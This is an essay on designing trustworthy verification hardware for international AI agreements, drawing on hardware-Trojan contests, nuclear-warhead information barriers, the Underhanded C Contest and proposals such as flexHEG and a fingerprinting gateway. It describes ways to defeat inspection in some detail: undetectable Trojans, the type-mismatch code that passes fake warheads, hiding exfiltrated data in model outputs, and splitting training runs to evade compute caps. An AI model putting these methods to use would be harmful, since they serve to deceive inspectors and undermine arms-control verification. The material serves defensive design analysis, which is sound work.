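Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2024) organised a contest to test how well that works, and published the results in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four competing teams, with 23 chip designers in total, had to find and fix the weak points in layouts for a 7 nm process, far newer than any in the Bochum experiment. Three specialists acted as attackers, inventing new Trojans and new ways to insert them as the defences improved.

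The rules followed commercial practice in requiring every defended layout to meet all timing requirements and manufacturing rules, so a design that no factory would make could not win. The organisers also barred both sides from using filler and spare cells, which real chips contain to occupy gaps or allow late repairs, because these offered an easy way to attack or defend that would have taught little.

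The attackers came out ahead, because even the most heavily optimised layouts kept some weaknesses they could exploit. The defences can still be useful, since a state may be content to make an attack harder and then look for it under a microscope. But the contest covered only Trojans that add circuitry, and an attacker can also swap an inverter for a buffer, which needs no extra space. Nobody manufactured the attacked chips, so the contest did not test whether inspectors would have found the Trojans.

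The participants may be more encouraging than the result. Judging by their affiliations, the four defending teams came from Fudan and Xidian universities in mainland China, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. The other contributors worked at New York University's campuses in New York and Abu Dhabi, at Carnegie Mellon, and in Estonia. Chinese and American researchers spent months attacking and defending the same chips under the same rules, while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. However, this was academic work on sample circuits, and neither government had anything at stake.

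In March 2025 Knechtel and colleagues released the contest files, including the layouts, Trojans, defences and scoring software, so anyone can rerun the contest or start another. A cipher contest leaves a similar record of published attacks. But a realistic chip contest also depends on commercial-grade design software and factory data, which a cipher contest does not need. A sponsor would have to obtain these for every team on equal terms.

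In some recent contests, entrants have used AI models to write Trojans into a chip's source code, and in others to find Trojans hidden by someone else. This helps with the public part of the process, where there is text for a model to read. It also brings back the problem of unequal access, because a state with a better model could hide its own Trojans more skilfully and find more of the other side's.

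### How many chips to destroy

The Bochum method destroys every chip it examines, so inspectors cannot use it on chips that will go into service. X-rays can image a chip without harming it, but at the necessary resolution they have so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Infrared light is gentler and cheaper but shows too little detail. For now, the two sides would have to destroy a random sample of chips and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

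Suppose that somebody has altered 1% of a large batch. A chip picked at random is then clean with probability 0.99, and the probability that 300 such chips are all clean is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one altered chip. A sample of 29 would give the same chance if 10% of the chips were altered, but it would need almost 3,000 if only 0.1% were.

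The number of devices that must be destroyed hardly depends on the size of the batch. Destroying 300 uses up 3% of a batch of 10,000 but 30% of a batch of 1,000. Imaging is a bigger burden. If each chip required as many images as the 65 nm chip did, 300 chips would require nearly 1.3 million.

Whether 1% is a sensible threshold depends on how many AI chips each device monitors. If every AI chip in a cluster of 10,000 had its own device, altering 1% of the devices would compromise the monitoring of only 100 chips, too few for the training runs an agreement would probably cover. If each device monitored the traffic of a thousand AI chips, there would be only ten devices, and a single altered one could hide a large violation. A sample would then have to include nearly all ten, and it would make more sense to manufacture many more devices than the cluster needs and destroy most of them.

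The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half of them, the chance of catching the cheat with 300 samples would fall from 95% to about 78%. If the attacker had used a pair of identical-looking cells, the chance would be zero, however many chips the inspectors destroyed.

Neither side should be able to predict which chips will be inspected. Designers of nuclear inspection equipment rely on random selection, and the two sides could do the same. They could draw the serial numbers using the same exchange of hashes that would let them jointly generate a standard's constants. They should draw the numbers only after the factory has finished, since a cheat who knew them in advance would not tamper with those chips.

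Testing a sample cannot detect changes made to the surviving chips afterwards. The Prover could replace a clean device in its rack with a rigged copy, or open the clean device and alter it. Seals and joint custody would protect the devices on their way to the data centre but not for years inside it. The inspectors could instead reserve part of their sample and take those devices later from working racks, on dates that the Prover does not know.

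Each device could also generate a private key internally while both sides watched, and use it to sign its reports. A replacement could not produce those signatures unless the Prover had extracted the key from the original. The Fraunhofer laboratory was attempting this kind of extraction with its probes and lasers.

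## Inspection instruments built jointly for nuclear disarmament

Arms-control researchers have been trying since the late 1980s to build an instrument that two rival states would both trust. If a treaty limited the number of nuclear warheads, inspectors would need to tell real warheads from dummies, or a state could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. A good detector can identify plutonium and uranium by their radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal what a warhead contains and how its parts are arranged, which nuclear states keep secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids them to help other countries build weapons, so they could not share such measurements with most inspectors.

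The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object but shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for "pass" or a red one for "fail". The host, who owns the warhead, must be confident that the device leaks nothing else. Establishing this is called certification. The inspector must be confident that the light reflects a genuine measurement and that the host has no hidden way to change it. Establishing this is called authentication. The host corresponds to the Prover in an AI agreement, and the inspector to the Verifier.

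Certification and authentication conflict. An inspector who doubts a result would like to take the device apart, but the host will not hand it over because it has measured a warhead and might still hold secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no device had satisfied both sides in almost thirty years of research.

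### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began planning how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties first looked for a measuring technique that could not pick up secrets. They found none and turned to information barriers.

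They also limited the inspection to checking plutonium in its secret shapes, without trying to prove that it had come from a warhead, because recognising particular warheads raised much greater security problems. The device had to establish that the container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade, and that there was more of it than an agreed minimum. Weapons-grade meant at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

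A gamma-ray detector can identify plutonium and measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, mainly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own, and the count gives the mass of plutonium-240. With invented figures, 150 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06 would mean 150 / 0.06 = 2,500 grams of plutonium-239. That would exceed the 2-kilogram minimum that Russian engineers later used.

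Experts from all three parties agreed on a provisional specification for the device, called AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma rays). *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its main protections. The computers had no hard drives, and secret data stayed in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The operator could only press simple switches. If anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cut the power.

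The device also had an open mode, which displayed the full measurements of unclassified samples. If those measurements were correct, the inspector had some reason to trust the lights in secure mode.

American engineers built two prototype inspection instruments. At the demonstration of the second, in 2000, a Russian delegation chose a sample for remeasurement and then examined the equipment, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. The prototypes suffered intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the information barrier hid the data needed to diagnose them. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone. This would help with repairs, but an inspector would have to accept the host's explanation of why the machine had stopped.

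By November 2001 the two governments had nearly finished negotiating a model verification agreement. Then the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest and chose, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". The project ended in 2002. The parties had largely settled the arrangements for one storage site in each country but never carried them out.

### An American inspection of a Russian machine

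Work on the instrument continued without the agreement. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it with US funding, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019). The Russian version relied more on software to protect secrets than earlier American versions had.

The machine had two computers. One controlled the equipment and had information on whether the item was secret. The other took the measurements and could not receive any information from the first, so it had no direct way to detect whether the machine was in the mode for secret items. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) presents this as the reason to trust that both modes worked alike. It is a good precaution, but the measuring computer still received the radiation data. Rigged software could have checked that data for an unusual pattern and worked correctly whenever the pattern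 was absent.

VNIIEF demonstrated the machine to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers were not allowed into the room with it. They sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was not an old one, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in the recording.

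The test samples were Russian-made plutonium standards. American experts had checked the data from earlier measurements of the samples, and the seals on their containers were verified during the demonstration. The observers chose which sample the machine would measure next. They also asked for a calibration with an empty container, and the display responded correctly.

These checks made the demonstration hard to fake, but they could not rule out a hidden function inside the machine. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication provides many layers of confidence but never certainty.

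Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, was encouraged that adversaries could design an instrument together, although it took a great deal of work. He thought the host would normally have to supply even jointly designed equipment, because its facilities have their own safety and security rules. That may well apply to AI data centres too.

The engineers benefited from a narrow problem, since the two sides had already agreed on what to measure and on keeping all of it behind the barrier. Luke doubted that work on a general-purpose instrument would succeed. States would similarly need to decide which AI rule a device should check before anyone could sensibly design it.

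There is still no treaty that would use such an instrument. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A US official presented its expiry as a reason to move beyond older ideas of arms control, in a statement summarised in CGSR's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026).

### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) describes this as the first collaboration on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They also held practice inspections, swapping roles for the first one. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, whose inspectors wanted to see a weapon dismantled. They swapped back in 2010, according to slides from JAEA (2016). In the early exercises, a radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon, so the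 British could take part without revealing anything about a real one (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

The United Kingdom and Norway designed the hardware and software together. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, and the second measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes. They published the software and circuit diagrams. Officials from twelve other states without nuclear weapons discussed the work with American specialists at a 2011 workshop (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

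This project was more open than the work with Russia, but it is weaker evidence about rivals because Britain and Norway are allies and had little reason to expect each other to sabotage the device. Neither prototype has been used under a treaty.

### Building spare copies to take apart

Inspection specialists have a partial answer to the problem of examining a device that has seen a warhead. They propose to make many identical copies and examine ones that have never been used:

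1. The two sides have a batch of devices or components made to an agreed design.
2. Each side picks some at random to take home and dismantle. The inspector looks for hidden switches, and the host looks for hidden memory or transmitters.
3. The two sides choose another copy at random for the inspection and guard it together until then.
4. The host keeps or destroys that copy afterwards, so no secret data leaves the site.

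Suppose the host had rigged one of ten copies. If the inspector chose one for use and dismantled the other nine, the rigged copy would be among those nine 90% of the time. Rigging all ten would guarantee that the inspector dismantled a rigged one.

A related method is the blind buy, in which one side buys ordinary components without telling the seller what they are for. Thron and colleagues note that the AVNG's standard electronic modules would have made random selection easier, but they describe random selection only as a possibility. Building dozens of copies of a machine whose detectors filled a room would be expensive. Random selection would suit a small AI verification device better, since a large data centre might need many copies anyway.

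### A processor from the 1970s

Taking a chip apart helps only if the inspector can understand what is inside, and the Bochum experiment with scanned chips showed how hard that is for modern ones. Kütt and Glaser therefore based an information barrier on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with only 4,237 transistors. They describe it as perhaps the best understood microprocessor at the transistor level. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a large working replica from separate transistors.

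Earlier barriers used much more complicated electronics. The table gives some examples from their paper.

| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Underlying software |
|---|---|---|---|
| US system developed for the Trilateral Initiative | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| UK–Norway | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Princeton's first version, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
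| Princeton's second version | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

The second Princeton device is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s, with two new expansion cards and a standard radiation detector. It first measures a trusted warhead and stores the result as a template. It then checks whether other warheads match. In two or three minutes it records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy and combines them into twelve groups, called bins. If T is the number in a bin of the template and M the number in the same bin of the new measurement, the device calculates

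χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² / T.

A bin with 400 counts in the template and 420 in the measurement adds 20² / 400 = 1 to the total. If the measurement had 600 counts, the bin would add 100, which was the pass mark in the tests. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times after adding a weak caesium source. The device clearly distinguished the two sets of measurements.

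The designers chose such an old chip for two reasons. It has so little computing power that hiding a useful extra function in it would be extremely difficult. And a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a weakness for use against an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

The second reason applies only to chips that really are that old. A host with a chip factory could put a new chip in an old-looking case, so Kütt and Glaser planned to X-ray the chips and compare them with the known design, or to test their age. The new expansion cards also need checking. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that old computers "ease but do not eliminate" the difficulty, because inspectors must still verify the stored software. It instead describes a barrier built from analogue circuits, which distinguished enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium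 fake.

The 6502 would be of limited use for AI verification. The Princeton device can record at most about 20,000 events a second, which would be ample for a power meter that takes a few readings a second but far too slow for a tap on the traffic between AI chips.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Simple hardware still has to run a program, and someone could hide a malicious function in it. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a public contest run by Binghamton University engineering professor Scott Craver, tested how well programmers could do this in very short, innocent-looking code. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, helped set that year's problem and offered a $1,000 prize.

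Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write the part of an information barrier that compares a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern. The code had to work correctly in normal use but accept a fake warhead under conditions the host could arrange. Short, readable code scored higher, as did bugs that could pass for honest mistakes (Craver, 2016, *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*).

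More than 40 people or teams entered. About a third used a calculation with an undefined result, such as 0 / 0. In C, a test of whether an undefined score is below the pass mark returns false, so a carelessly written program accepts the fake. One runner-up left out a single letter, so the program calculated a sine instead of checking for infinite numbers. Another runner-up's program failed if the host changed the computer's clock so that a scan appeared to end before it began.

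The winner, Linus Åkesson of Sweden, published his 66 lines of code in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). His cheat relied on the two sizes in which computers usually store numbers with decimals, eight bytes and four. One file of his program stored the measurements as eight-byte numbers. The file that compared them omitted the line that would have told it so, and it used the computer's standard definition, which was four bytes. It therefore read every number as two shorter ones. Åkesson (2015) explains the consequences:

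- The program compared only the left half of the spectrum, because it expected the same number of values at half the length.
- The second piece of each number was always zero, since radiation counts are whole numbers, and so it had no effect.
- The first piece came out as a heavily compressed version of the true value, roughly in proportion to its eighth root. Values of 10 and 1,000 became about 2.6 and 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrank to less than twofold.

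A host could leave a little plutonium in a fake to produce peaks in the right places, then add another radioactive material whose peak fell in the half the program ignored. The extra radiation would also satisfy a separate check on total radiation. Åkesson tried 1,000 crude forgeries containing 10% of the genuine material. Many failed, but a cheating state could use the best of them or design a better one.

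Each file looked normal by itself, and the comparison used a standard formula. A reviewer had to notice a missing line and work out what the computer would do without it. That depended on the type of processor, so the reviewer also had to know which machine would run the published code. If an inspector found the fault, the host could plausibly call it an accident.

The contest does not show how often competent reviewers would miss such a cheat, because the judges knew that every program contained one and had the entrants' explanations. Testing might also have exposed Åkesson's entry if the tester had thought to try, for example, a spectrum that differed from the reference only on the right-hand side.

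NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* noted that inspectors had several ways to gain confidence in hardware, including random selection and blind buys, but no agreed way to develop trustworthy software. Two states could each write their own version of the software from the same formula, and the device would show a green light only if both versions agreed. A cheat in one state's program could then not pass a fake by itself.

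### Joint development compared with open competition

The AVNG took eleven and a half years from the first expert meetings to the demonstration, while AES took less than five from announcement to final standard. Luke called the AVNG's timescale "much too long" and blamed delays on staff turnover, budgets and policymakers. A contest depends less on particular people, because if one team gives up, the others can continue.

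Governments probably preferred joint development because it gives them more control over secrets. But the main secret was the warhead, and the instrument's design could be made public. Britain and Norway published theirs, and Craver gave the whole problem to strangers by inventing two countries and describing the radiation in general terms. The same should be possible for AI, where a state needs to protect its model weights and data but could let anyone study the device that checks them.

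Openness also brought in more people with a reason to look for ways to cheat. The AVNG's designers came from three parties that all wanted the machine to work, while Craver's contest attracted more than 40 entries in three months, each meant to demonstrate a clever way to cheat.

However, the American observers in Sarov had followed the machine from the first concept to the finished hardware, so they recognised every component and knew how the operators should use the machine. A Verifier would need this kind of familiarity, unlike users of AES, and a contest for a published design would not provide it by itself.

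## Open designs proposed for AI verification hardware

The engineers who built the AVNG agreed on what it should measure before they designed it. Researchers working on AI verification have no treaty to design for, and have proposed several quite different kinds of device. One would sit beside every AI chip and check its computations. Others would instead monitor the cables between chips, the power supply or the data centre's connection to the outside world.

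### The flexHEG module

David Dalrymple developed the original concept of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), and the British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, all dated April 2025. A FlexHEG module combines a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules, with a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

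Petrie and colleagues propose placing the guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, where it would encrypt and sign whatever leaves. Like an information barrier in nuclear verification, it could then issue a signed statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

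Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that the processor could observe the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, internal counters and power use. Anyone trying to cheat would have to falsify every source the processor used and keep them consistent. Petrie and Aarne consider the most robust arrangement to be an "interlock", through which all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass. The module's designers would then have less need to understand or trust the AI chip's internals, which are usually proprietary.

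An interlock could replace a server's network card. Amazon already fits its own cards to servers built around Nvidia's chips, so a third party could plausibly do the same. Building the module into new AI chips would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work on the change to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work.

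Their list of 25 requirements is much like the criteria in a NIST call. It covers security and the absence of back doors, as well as cooling, reliability and false alarms. They guess that developers would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, or 20% with high-level political support. They also wanted the module ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

### Counting operations across a cluster

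A cap on the size of a training run is hard to check because thousands of chips share the work and pass results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place.

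Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed and attach the whole list to any data it sends. When a processor receives a list, it keeps the higher figure for each chip. In the example, A's final list has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. With a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips exchange.

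A developer could get round the cap by stopping a run, saving the half-trained model and feeding it, disguised as ordinary data, into a "new" run. To prevent this, the module would record a hash of everything that enters. The data would then need either an auditor's explanation or a long wait. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs and nine waits to reach 10^27 operations, and the waits alone would take more than two years.

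The processor must also check that the AI chip did the calculations it reported, which it could do by repeating a random portion of them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor about 1/192 as powerful could check one unit at a time.

There are some rules that no such device could verify compliance with. Petrie and colleagues point out, for example, that searching a program for security flaws is the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

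### Who could change the rules

The states could set the module only to verify compliance, or also to enforce it by stopping the AI chip from breaking a rule. AI changes quickly, so they would need a way to update the rules on devices already in use. The module would accept an update only if enough of the approved parties had signed it. If four out of five states had to sign, no state could impose a rule alone, and any two could block one. Minor changes might need fewer signatures, and an update could change the voting rules themselves.

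Requiring several signatures would prevent one government from quietly revising the device to weaken it, as the NSA may have done with Dual EC in 2007. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that each module's AI chip should stop working unless the module installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months. This would keep security fixes current, but a state could shut down a rival's data centres by refusing to sign.

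*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers two remedies for such disputes, keeping the old rules in force longer or falling back on a basic set agreed in advance. Leaving enforcement out would be simpler. As Petrie and colleagues argue, a module that only verifies gives states no new power to coerce. A verification-only module seems the better choice for a first device, although a rigged interlock could still disrupt the chip behind it.

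### Detecting tampering

Enclosures for verification-only modules must be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can open many of them without leaving traces. If a module also enforces rules, its enclosure must respond to an attack before the attacker can disable the module.

One common method is to embed a fine wire mesh in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power. Another method derives the signing key from the enclosure's own electrical properties, so that cutting into the enclosure destroys the key. Generating the key can take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine this method with faster sensors.

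Besides erasing its keys, the module could respond to an attack by destroying the AI chip, either with a voltage surge or by igniting a thin layer of reactive material on its surface. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Heat makes the enclosure harder to design. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving a path for a probe. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but it would have to include spare chips, because some would eventually fail and nobody could open it to replace them.

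Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken these products, but their manufacturers had published little about how they worked. The cost per device is important because a state might have to open thousands of enclosures to hide a large training run. Public attacks on competing designs could provide an estimate of that cost.

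### Agreeing on one design

Because the module is meant to stand in for a neutral inspector, Petrie and colleagues want every state to be able to examine the whole design. The quickest way to get an open design is to adapt an existing one, such as OpenTitan. But Aarne and Petrie worry that reviewers who examine a finished design may miss a subtle weakness introduced early on, and they cite Dual EC as a precedent. If experts from both sides designed the module together, they could ask for a justification of each choice as it came up. Aarne and Petrie think joint design is especially important for the enclosure, because nobody can prove mathematically that it meets its specification, as is sometimes possible for a circuit.

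Blocs that cannot cooperate even this far could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The module would lock if the two outputs differed, much as an information barrier could require two independently written programs to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% would be bearable. But either bloc could lock the module by making its own chip give a wrong answer. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

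Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The chips' regular structure might make them easier to check under a microscope. The two sides could load different configurations that do the same job, so a factory could not easily plant a Trojan in advance.

After choosing a design, the states would have to oversee its manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000. If somebody had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have only a 63% chance of including at least one of them, so the states would also post their own staff in the factory and assign devices to customers at random. Independent researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

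### Devices outside the chip

Baker and colleagues also consider security features built into the AI chips. These would give the clearest view of a chip's work, but a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices would be cheaper to replace, and suppliers the Verifier trusts could build them with security as the top priority. Baker and colleagues class flexHEG as a kind of network tap and also describe simpler taps and sensors.

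How much a tap can record depends on where it is placed. Connections between AI chips carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware, and tapping them would require redesigning it. Connections between servers are easier to reach and carry about 100 gigabytes per second, but they reveal less about what each chip is doing. Even there, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples.

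The Verifier would then have to show that the samples could have come only from the declared work, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A contest limited to hardware could therefore produce an excellent tap but no way to interpret its recordings.

Analogue sensors such as power meters can be very simple, but inferring a chip's work from its power use is imprecise. A state might hide a small share of its computing within the margin of error, especially if each sensor covers a whole rack of servers. Sensors also cannot show that the work was done as declared, so the Verifier would have to re-run parts of it on a trusted cluster.

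### What each layer would need

Each of these devices has several layers: analysis software runs on an operating system, which relies on firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe how states might disclose, authenticate, test and repair each layer.

The options for disclosure are the same at every layer. The designers can publish everything or reveal parts in confidence, or the Verifier can rely on a designer and factory it already trusts. Testing is similar too, combining ordinary tests, attacks by outside experts and, for small designs, mathematical proof. The layers differ in how to confirm that the device matches the disclosed design and how to fix a flaw.

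| Layer | Checking that the device matches the disclosed design | Responding to a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Application, operating system and hypervisor (software that keeps programs separate) | Start-up checks that allow only approved software, and a trusted program for translating source code | Software update, or cancelling the device's keys |
| Firmware | Start-up checks, plus scans of the memory that holds the firmware | Software update where possible, otherwise the same measures as for hardware |
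| Hardware | Taking apart and scanning a random sample, watching manufacture, or both | Cancelling keys, withdrawing the device or relying on other methods |

A verification device does far less than a general-purpose computer, so its software can be smaller and easier to secure. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Open-source hypervisors with only tens of thousands of lines already exist.

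Hardware is harder to check at every step. Baker and colleagues warn that if both sides translate the source code into a chip layout to compare the results, the translation programs may not give the same layout twice. They add that translating the code for a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. A small, simple device would need much less computing power.

### A gateway with no shared processor

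Another approach is to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop a state from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work:

1. The Prover and the Verifier each supply a random-number generator. Each side commits to its numbers before seeing the other's, as in the joint generation of a standard's constants, and the gateway combines them.
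2. A component called a warden overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label where the Prover could hide a message. It uses the shared random numbers, or zeros where those will do. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. Another processor calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the contents.
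4. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes, and the Verifier can confirm that the warden uses the right numbers.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The Prover delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation to see whether it gives the same result.

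As with samples of chips, about 3,000 random checks would probably expose a Prover who had misreported one record in 1,000. Each side relies on its own components and on the physics of light, so neither has to prove that the other's chips are free of Trojans. Cankaya and colleagues cite an Oxford survey from April 2026 that concluded no single check on chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

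The biggest remaining gap is that the Prover can hide information in the AI's own answers. The same model can give slightly different outputs when it runs again, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and the Prover can use them to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this amounts to 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits per second, enough for the Prover to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

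Exactly repeatable computation would close most of this gap. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released open-source software for making computation repeatable that apparently runs with little loss of speed. A Western Verifier could inspect and use this software.

But the gateway monitors only what passes through it, so without other checks, a state could train a forbidden model and use it inside the building, or send results out over a hidden link.

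### Should every part be public?

The main argument against openness is that it helps a Prover cheat. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could study a published device for ways to fool it, especially if the designers didn't have time to make it fully secure. They suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential, so that a cheating Prover also has to worry about checks it has never seen.

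Petrie and Aarne discuss the same problem for software meant to recognise forbidden work from patterns such as power use. A Prover with a copy could keep adjusting a forbidden program until the software failed to detect it. Secrecy would make this harder, but they doubt that anyone could keep the software secret from a state, and some agreements would require it to be open. Instead, they suggest updating the software periodically and running each new version on old records, so that a state whose forbidden work escaped one version would risk being caught by a later one.

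Whether a Prover will accept secrecy depends on which part of the system is secret. It has good reason to refuse an undisclosed circuit in its own data centre, but it might accept undisclosed test questions on a trusted cluster if, as Baker and colleagues propose, it could confirm that the cluster released only a pass or fail result. Random inspections are also compatible with openness, because both sides know the method and only the choice of sample stays secret, like a key under Kerckhoffs's principle.

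Open designs may also require companies to reveal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips, but this does little to reassure the owners. Petrie and Aarne answer the concern better by proposing a small, separate guarantee processor whose design can be public while the AI chip beside it stays proprietary.

Open designs also attract more scrutiny. One expert told Baker and colleagues of a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix the flaws it finds.

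### What exists so far

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that the "vast majority" of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. But they thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They also pointed out that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as by letting inspectors into data centres.

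Progress since then looks modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, still places flexHEG among those that require research and development. The mechanisms closest to use mostly support monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those a treaty would most need are further from use.

Petrie and Aarne mention a working flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements. The gateway is still only a specification and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, compared with 100 billion on a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so several groups could afford to build competing versions.

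Some chips already on the market offer a related feature called confidential computing, which isolates a program inside the chip and signs a record of what ran. Nvidia and Huawei are among the companies that have built or announced it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests without exposing confidential material. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

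Baker and colleagues list two amounts of philanthropic funding, $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more generally. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a dedicated, publicly backed and open research programme, perhaps modelled on those of the US defence research agency DARPA.

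The NIST contest that Baker and colleagues mention would take place after developers had built and piloted the devices but before mass production. Its purpose would be to find flaws in finished devices, whereas NIST used the attacks on the AES candidates to help choose which one to adopt.

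## What the cases share, and how a contest for AI verification hardware could run

A contest for verification hardware would ideally meet five conditions: researchers from both rival states enter it, outsiders gain something by breaking the entries, the sponsor has limited discretion, anyone can rebuild the winning design, and both states accept the result. The table compares ten cases on these conditions.

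| Case | Entrants from rival states | Public attack, with rewards | Limits on the sponsor's discretion | Anyone can rebuild the result | Acceptance by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | No | Yes | Weak: NIST chose alone | Yes | Not as China's national cipher |
| NIST post-quantum | Yes | Yes | Weak: NIST chose alone | Yes | Partial: Chinese companies use it |
| Dual EC | No contest | Yes, but NIST took no action for years | Weak | Yes | NIST withdrew it |
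| Simon and Speck at ISO | No, NSA designs only | Yes | Strong: a minority could block them | Yes | No |
| ZUC in 4G | No, one Chinese design | Yes, after a private review | Strong: 3GPP could refuse | Yes | Yes, as an option |
| NGCC | Invited, none confirmed | Promised | Weak: ICCS may alter winners | Expected | Too early to say |
| OpenTitan | No contest | Some laboratory testing | Moderate: a board of members | Partly | Untested |
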